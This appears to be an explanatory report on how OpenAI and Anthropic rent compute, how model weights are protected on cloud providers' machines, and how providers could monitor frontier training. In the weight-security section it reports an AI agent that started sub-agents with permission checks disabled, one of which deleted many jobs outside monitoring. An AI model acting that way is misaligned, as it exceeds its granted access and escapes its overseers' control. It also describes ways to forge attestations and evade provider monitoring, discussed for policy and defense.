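| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | Operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | First chips due around the end of 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | SoftBank | Under construction in April 2026 |
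| Southern Ohio | SB Energy | Unclear | First computing capacity due in 2028 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Unclear | Power due in stages from 2028 to 2032 |

These plans can change quickly. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to take the 900-megawatt site next door.

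OpenAI has mostly chosen to rent. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for the Ohio campus, which SB Energy will own and operate on the grounds of a former uranium plant. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else wants it, Nvidia would cover the fall in the site's value, up to $105 billion. Some of the parties evidently wanted more security than OpenAI's promise to pay rent. The guarantee also ties OpenAI more closely to Nvidia, which makes the chips at Abilene and will supply those in Ohio, so OpenAI still relies on one chip company even though it has several cloud providers.

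The Georgia project is the main exception. OpenAI is designing and developing the site itself and has arranged for 3.2 gigawatts of power, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that the site is the first OpenAI has designed and led, and that it will cost about $30 billion. In October 2026, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who previously ran infrastructure at Musk's xAI, in charge of its computing and data-center work.

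The move away from Microsoft has also changed who might notice a dangerous experiment. Azure's usage records now cover only part of OpenAI's training. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention their joint Deployment Safety Board when they announced new terms in 2025 and 2026. Oracle's public assurances about Abilene are about money and construction. Oracle could presumably cut off OpenAI's access to the machines, but OpenAI could take the work elsewhere, as it did with Dota 2. If OpenAI ends up running the Georgia site itself, there may be no cloud provider there.

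## Anthropic's use of several competing providers

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, whereas OpenAI spent years getting out of an exclusive deal with one provider. All four of Anthropic's providers also compete with it. Google makes the Gemini models, SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok, and Amazon and Microsoft develop models too.

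The terms became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a US company must first file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, that describes its finances and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it three times in November. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, which would raise about $79 billion for the company before fees.

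### What Anthropic has promised each provider

The terms below come from readings of the filings by Sean and by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Provider | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
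| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, and for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimum commitments, subject to some adjustments. The SpaceX amount is a maximum, and Anthropic could pay far less.

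Even the firm figures change quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and almost $7 billion higher a week later.

Anthropic can afford all its commitments for the next year. It expected to pay $69.8 billion on them in the 12 months after September 30, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. Its ability to pay in later years depends on growth, since its customers can mostly cut their spending with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

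### Why the published totals differ

In October, Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank, so reporters and analysts calculated their own totals. Examples are in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the total on November 2 and raised it on November 10.

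| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | Purchase commitments, plus estimated payments for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Overall estimate from the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
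| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

Kahn's lowest figure, $475 billion, includes $389.9 billion for the four big providers. That equals the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft plus SpaceX's full $120.5 billion. Anthropic might never have to pay the SpaceX amount, which is about a quarter of the $475 billion.

Leases explain most of the gap between the low and high totals. By June 30, Anthropic had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and had signed another $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). New and amended agreements after that date added about $245 billion. The three figures add up to about $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, but they overlap, so the total is only rough.

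Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the most complete, but not all of it is firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that about $213.8 billion covers deals that someone can still terminate, or that depend on a supplier first finding money, buildings or permits. For instance, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. That is less than six weeks of what Anthropic would pay SpaceX at full delivery, so the conditional deals probably include little of the SpaceX contract.

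The total also excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated it would pay for computing whose price and quantity it had not fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers at least $276.2 billion and has signed for about $900 billion altogether. If everything goes ahead, it will pay about half of the $900 billion before the end of 2030.

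### The 90-day exit from SpaceX

Anthropic first rented machines from SpaceX in May 2026. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for three years, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The machines are at two SpaceX data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026), so Anthropic was renting machines at the site where a competitor was building its next model.

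By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, with full delivery expected in December. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first agreement could end by early April and the second by the end of May.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half its computing bill, and wrote that this cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its long-term contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The similar figures suggest that most of the short-term computing came from SpaceX, though neither company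 has confirmed this.

The notice period is riskier for Anthropic if SpaceX uses it. Anthropic normally arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so three months would not be enough to replace machines on this scale. SpaceX can leave more easily than the other suppliers, and in the short run it may also be the largest. At full delivery its computing would cost about $37 billion a year, compared with a combined average of roughly $34 billion a year for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums.

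A sudden exit would also hurt SpaceX, since Customer B provided 34.5% of its revenue, so SpaceX is unlikely to end the deal abruptly while it has no other use for the machines. But if xAI needed them for a big training run, Musk would have to choose between the customer's payments and his own lab's research.

### Running one model on different chips

Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs or Nvidia's GPUs, and it told investors that this took "years of significant investment". It recently added a fourth chip family, made by AMD.

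One drawback of using several providers is duplicated programming. Much of a model's speed depends on kernels, small programs that control how a chip moves numbers through its memory and in what order it combines them. Engineers have to write and tune kernels separately for each chip family, and they may have to do it again for each new model design.

The chips can also give slightly different answers. Labs often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format there is no 257, and a chip that adds 1 to 256 rounds the result back to 256. The order of addition then matters:

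- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips that split up a long sum in different ways round at different points. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but a language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change the choice and everything that follows it.

A lab therefore has to test the model separately on each kind of chip. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes what happens when this testing misses something. Users had complained for weeks that Claude was giving worse answers, and Anthropic found three overlapping faults.

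The first, which had little to do with chips, began on August 5, when Anthropic started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected was 0.8% initially and reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic.

The second was a configuration mistake on TPU servers on August 25. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters.

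The third was a good example of how numerical differences cause trouble. It developed over several months:

1. Claude computed token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU works most naturally in 32-bit numbers. Google's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, was allowed to use the higher precision in some places for speed.
2. Two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could then disagree, and the best token sometimes dropped out of the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.
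3. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch properly. They removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the TPU code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model settings this method returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed. It had been slow to find the cause partly because the symptoms differed between platforms and its standard tests missed the problems users described. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so tests that scored only the final answer did not detect the fault.

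Two of the three faults were specific to TPUs, so a lab with only Nvidia chips would have avoided them. Such a lab could still have had the routing error or its own compiler bugs. The incident is fair evidence that using several chip families requires more testing, but not that any one family is unreliable.

Using several providers also creates a safety risk. If a lab tests a model for dangerous behavior on one kind of chip and then serves it on another, it assumes the two versions behave alike. That will usually be close to true, but in August 2025 the assumption failed for ordinary answers, and no alarm went off.

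Different types of chips are hard to combine in one large experiment, because machines that exchange gradients at every step work best when they are identical. Anthropic can train one model on Trainium and another on TPUs, or train on one and serve customers from the other. Its four big contracts give it several places to run a frontier experiment, but the size of its largest run still depends on the size of its largest cluster.

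### Shares without votes

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. Zinner lists SpaceX only as a supplier.

The cloud providers' shares give them much less power than Microsoft's early stake in OpenAI gave Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" mostly hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. Amazon has agreed to own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit.

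These limits do not cap how much money the investors have at stake. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. About $146 billion of this was in loans that convert into shares. Some of these loans had not converted because conversion would have put Amazon over its 12% limit.

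Both companies have also promised more money, with conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google will provide up to $20 billion, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on terms in certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses its targets.

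A cloud provider with no vote can still influence a lab that needs its next payment. Anthropic had more than $130 billion on hand before it went public, so these payments give Amazon and Google little leverage today. Anthropic would need the payments much more in a downturn, when Google would be entitled to withhold some of its money.

Cape Fear Advisors found that the non-voting shares also keep Anthropic's largest commercial relationships out of the parts of the prospectus where investors would normally look for them. Companies must list their principal shareholders and their dealings with related parties, but the rules define both groups by voting stock.

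### Whether several suppliers make Anthropic independent

Anthropic is freer than OpenAI was in 2023, because no provider can veto a restructuring or stop Anthropic from renting elsewhere. Its software runs on every major kind of chip, so it can move new work to whichever provider offers the best terms. If one provider had a long outage, Anthropic would lose part of its capacity but could continue on the rest.

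Anthropic is much less free to stop paying its providers. Its minimum spending commitments to Google and Microsoft last until 2033, and those to Amazon until 2036, so if it moves a job from Amazon to Google, it may end up paying both. Anthropic also told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than its machines could meet. It therefore has no spare capacity to fall back on if a provider drops out.

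Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers for sales. Cloud marketplaces, through which providers offer Claude to their own customers, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Persuading thousands of businesses to buy Claude elsewhere would be harder than the technical job of moving a training run to another cloud.

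Anthropic acknowledged some of these risks in the prospectus, warning that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete.

The suppliers also have ties to one another. Google reportedly owns around 6% of SpaceX and agreed to pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to robonomics in *SpaceX*. A shortage of Nvidia chips, or a fall in investors' willingness to finance data centers, could hurt several of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

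#### Anthropic Direct

Through a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that other companies run for it. The first of these opened in 2026. Anthropic commits to each building early and chooses most of the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.

Anthropic will own little of these data centers, although people often describe it as building its own. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Partners find the land and power, Fluidstack provides development and operations, and the chipmaker Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic. Rent on the five-year equipment leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom has also offered to finance some of that rent, so it may become Anthropic's lender as well as its lessor.

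Some of the power and building contracts last 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases, and Anthropic has to cover the fuel costs of some gas-fired plants with no upper limit. Anthropic would then depend on landlords, lenders and power companies instead of rival AI developers. That is probably better, because landlords don't need the machines for a competing model of their own.

If Anthropic leases buildings and schedules the computing work there itself, fewer outsiders may be able to notice a dangerous experiment. Anthropic already splits its work among four clouds, so each provider sees only part of it. In a building Anthropic runs itself, there may be no cloud provider keeping detailed usage records. No contract terms made public so far give a provider the right to inspect Anthropic's experiments for safety or to stop one.

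Securities law has had more effect on what Anthropic discloses about safety than its cloud contracts have. In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It had to disclose this because the news could affect its share price, and the public found out at the same time as investors.

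### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

In 2026 the US government came close to cutting Anthropic off from all of its cloud providers. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

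On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are defense contractors. Taken literally, the order would have forced each of them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing capacity, its largest sales channel and several major investors at once.

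The formal designation the following week was narrower. Amodei wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, not to a contractor's other dealings with Anthropic. Microsoft announced that its lawyers had reached a similar conclusion, so it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for non-defense work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case.

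The later contracts are better evidence than these statements. Even if the designation worried the providers, it did not stop them from doing business with Anthropic. Google signed its cloud deal and bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March, Amazon signed in April, and SpaceX started renting machines to Anthropic in May.

The government's case is based on the control a developer keeps over its model. Anthropic trains Claude, decides what it will refuse to do and supplies its updates. Officials argued that a company that objected to a military operation might use that control to interfere with it. Anthropic replied that it could not switch off or alter Claude inside the military's systems. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits it wanted.

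A developer shapes how its model behaves, and the military could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose terms it rejects. But it could have done that by buying from another supplier. The attempt to cut off Anthropic's dealings with every defense contractor went well beyond protecting military systems, which makes the claim of retaliation easier to believe.

The courts have split because the government used two different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply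 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

So far the designation has restricted Anthropic's sales to the military much more than its access to rented computing. A broader order could restrict that access too. Anthropic can replace one provider with another after a dispute over price or chips, but switching might not help against such an order, because all four of its largest suppliers have the same government as a customer.

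## Protecting model weights on a provider's machines

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centers, and all three develop models that compete with it. Anthropic has little choice, because a lab that rents chips has to put its weights on the provider's machines. The chips can train a model or use it to answer customers only if its weights are in their memory. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot take the copy back.

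Providers routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic. But ordinary chips cannot compute on encrypted data at a useful speed, so they have to decrypt the weights first. Therefore, while a model runs on a standard rented machine, its weights are readable in hardware that another company's staff repair and guard.

### Who could reach the weights

| Who | How they might get the weights | What the lab controls | What the provider controls |
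|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's staff | Misusing their own access | Who gets access, and who has to approve it | Tools that enforce the lab's rules |
| The provider's staff | Tampering with servers, or with the software that manages them | Sometimes the encryption keys, but little else | Vetting, locks, cameras and access logs |
| Outside attackers | Breaking into either company or one of its suppliers | Its own accounts, devices and software | Buildings, networks and the separation between customers |

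In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and people with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Copying a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection but 44 hours at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team time to notice.

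Anthropic's threat model includes physical attacks, but none of the ten controls deals with physical access to a provider's servers. A thief with that access may be able to steal the weights without using the network.

The danger also grows with the number of sites. Anthropic warned in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its exposure increases as it adds computing from providers with uneven security, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a lab keeps copies of its weights at 20 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

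Labs also have to monitor their own AI agents. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs disappeared.

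### What Anthropic promised in 2025

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in May 2025 required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not show that it met the standard, it would restrict releases and further scaling.

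| Attackers the promise covered | Attackers it excluded |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers and terrorist groups | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks using unknown software flaws |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it |
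| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |

Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's machines, even if the partner used different safeguards.

Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision". Eight days after the revision, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

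Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. It added that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. That may be true inside Anthropic, but the number could be much larger if people who work for its cloud providers also count as insiders.

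### The dispute over provider insiders

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published an argument that he had earlier sent to Anthropic privately. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, which includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
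2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive could give an espionage team almost unlimited access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs or redirect a new job to a different server. Anthropic would struggle to detect this.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

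Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He cared more about whether the policy meant anything than about the danger of theft. He did not think the choice was especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment. Habryka asked whether that held even if a provider's executives ordered the theft. Clinton then pointed to the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders. This is a different defense, because it means Anthropic had never promised to stop this kind of attack.

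Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and was by then working at Anthropic, also considered the threat out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. With models at Claude's level of ability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, so he thought it was enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers.

Much of the argument was about the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at other companies who had authorized access. Habryka estimated that a definition this broad would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would expect 50 to 100.

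Karnofsky answered that he meant people with permission to access the weights, and he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that. But Habryka's objection still applied under this narrower definition, because it excludes a data-center manager who can reach the machine but has no permission to access the weights. That manager would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would still have promised to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not confident.

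Habryka has the better reading of the text, because Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' machines in a separate clause. Whether Anthropic broke its promise is less clear. That depends on how well the providers' machines are secured against the providers' own staff, and neither side published evidence on this.

Executives seem unlikely to order a theft of model weights, at least at Amazon, which would be stealing from a company it partly owns. But a technician who needs money, or whom a foreign government has recruited, does not have that reason to hold back.

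People at partner companies sometimes abuse their position. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a software flaw in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

### How the policy reads now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but kept the exclusion and essentially the same definition of sophisticated insiders in that month's risk report. It did not say whether a provider's staff fit that definition. Anthropic still aims to stop corporate espionage, so the two sides could have the same argument today.

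The latest version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's recommendations are much stricter for AI that could dramatically speed up research, the threshold it discussed with investors in November. At that threshold, developers should be able to argue that top-tier states could not do significantly more harm by stealing the weights, and that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not do much damage. The controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards on its own. Its own plans at this level include ambitious security research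 and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would check for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems.

An exception in Anthropic's recommendations could also settle the dispute about providers. If a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, companies would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then rely on an agreement with Google or Microsoft for protection it cannot yet get from technology, although the agreement would not stop a technician acting alone.

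### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft promise

Google and Microsoft can protect their own models more easily, because they can train them in their own data centers, with their own technicians. Google DeepMind tied its security goals to a scale from the research organization RAND in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and recommended higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. The scale runs from level 1, for amateur attackers, to level 5, for the most capable states. Microsoft promised in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats.

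OpenAI is in a position closer to Anthropic's because it runs models on computers owned by Microsoft, Oracle and others. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it required stronger security controls for models that reach "High" capability. A year earlier, it had called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, and for data-center security that could withstand insiders.

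None of the three companies published a list of excluded attackers as specific as Anthropic's, so it is harder to accuse them of breaking a promise. Karnofsky concluded in his exchange with Habryka that so much detail was probably a bad idea, because nobody can predict which measures will matter most. His point about prediction is reasonable, but Habryka could find the gap only because Anthropic had specified which attackers it meant to stop.

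### How confidential computing works

A lab can also use hardware designed to keep its owner from reading what is on it. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using it, and it releases the weights only to a machine that can prove what software it is running:

1. **The processor encrypts its memory.** It creates a key that never leaves the chip and encrypts whatever it writes to memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Some accelerators instead keep the data in memory inside the chip's package and block outside access to it.
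2. **The machine records what it is running.** As it starts up, it calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. **The chip signs a report.** The report contains the hash, a random number that the lab has just sent, and a new public key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The chip signs with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
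4. **The lab checks the report.** Its key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. **The lab releases the key to the weights.** The server encrypts this key so that only the protected program can open it. If the report does not match, the server sends nothing, and the provider is left with a file it cannot read.

The signed report is called an attestation. It means the lab no longer has to trust every technician at the provider, but the lab still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. This works best if the manufacturer is a separate company, such as Nvidia. With Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, the provider could be the one signing the attestation meant to protect the lab from that same provider.

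Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from machines using Intel's and AMD's confidential computing, including keys for signing reports. Someone with a signing key can forge a report, and the lab's server may then release the weights to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the technology's scope, but a provider's staff are best placed to carry them out.

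#### Large clusters

Large training runs are harder to protect than a single server. Every machine has to pass the check before it joins, including any replacement for one that fails during the run. In data parallelism, where each machine holds a full copy of the model, compromising one machine is enough to steal all the weights. If the lab splits the model across machines, a thief has to compromise several to get them all.

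The machines also have to encrypt the gradients they exchange at every step, since these reveal information about the model and its data. In the earlier example of a 1-billion-parameter model, chips on an 800-gigabit-per-second link spent 4% of each step waiting. If encryption cut the speed to 50 gigabits per second, the wait would rise to 39% of each step. Nvidia's newer GPUs can encrypt the direct links between them in hardware, which avoids much of this delay inside a server. The wider network and the other chips in the cluster need their own protection.

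Weights are easier to protect when serving a finished model, because each copy needs only a small group of machines. Anthropic has published a design for serving models confidentially, but Habryka wrote that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centers as of November 2025.

### Hiding the job along with the weights

If confidential computing works, the provider cannot read the lab's code or data. It still knows who the customer is, how many chips are running, for how long and how much power they use, and it can still switch them off. But it may be unable to tell an ordinary training run from one that teaches a model to attack power stations. Better protection against theft could therefore weaken one of the few outside checks on a lab, just as governments and researchers are considering whether providers should monitor training.

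One commenter on Habryka's post went further and suggested that poor security might have benefits. If rivals can steal a model, companies have less reason to race to build it, and other governments could examine stolen weights to see whether the model threatens them. The commenter called this "a terrible solution to auditing" but doubted that a better one would arrive soon. But a lab can't choose who steals its weights, and a criminal group that stole them could use the model without safeguards and would have no reason to report what it found.

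Attestation is a better way to combine secrecy with oversight, because a lab can use the same signed reports to prove selected facts about a job. The lab would first agree with the provider or a regulator on a small program that runs alongside the training code in the protected environment. The program might count the operations, record the hash of the finished weights, or run a safety test on them. The attestation would show that the agreed program was running unaltered, and the program would sign its results. An outsider could then learn that a run had stayed under an agreed limit, or that a particular set of weights had passed a given test, without seeing the weights.

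A signature proves only which program ran, so someone outside the lab still has to check that the program measures what it should. The training code must also be unable to falsify what the program observes. Researchers change training code all the time, and every change produces a new hash, so having outsiders approve a small, stable measuring program is more practical than having them approve the whole system. That program can measure only what its designers anticipated. A lab could pass a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons while training a model that is dangerous in some other way, or run the risky part of the work on machines outside the agreement.

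The lab also has to agree to all this, and it has an interest in proving as little as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to hide their methods from providers that compete with them. A provider could make the measuring program a condition of renting its machines, but a lab that objected might switch to a competing provider that does not require it.

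## Cloud providers as monitors of frontier training

Under most monitoring proposals, governments would place the same duties on every large provider, because labs can switch between them. Heim and colleagues made a detailed case for this in 2024. They compare cloud companies to banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. Only a few companies can host a frontier experiment, so a regulator could learn a lot from them without having to find every developer.

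### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects models and data with locks, guards and network defenses. Heim and colleagues thought existing measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not expert, state-backed groups.

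As record keepers, cloud providers would store information about who used how much compute, and when. They already do most of this for billing and maintenance. Governments could use the totals to follow trends, and investigators could trace a harmful model to the company that trained it after an accident.

As a verifier, a cloud provider also checks what its customers report. Suppose a lab says it used a cluster to train several small models, which fall under lighter rules than one large model. The provider would compare this with its usage data and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, but riskier work might need continuous monitoring.

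A cloud provider acting as an enforcer limits or cuts off compute. For instance, the law could forbid a provider to supply machines for a very large training run until the lab proves that it has notified the government. A provider could also slow down a suspicious job while someone investigates, much as a bank holds up a payment.

Providers could write some of these conditions into their terms of service without waiting for a law. But a provider that shut down a customer's expensive experiment on its own judgment would presumably be sued. That is a good reason for the formal rules that Heim and colleagues recommend, which would set out who may use how much compute and who has the authority to stop them.

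### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and studied the privacy policies of others, to find out what data they collect.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | How a customer might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | False documents or shell companies |
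| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | The largest training run the customer could have done | Splitting the work between providers |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines are working together, and roughly on what kind of job | Changing the job's pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | A closer estimate of the operations performed | The same |
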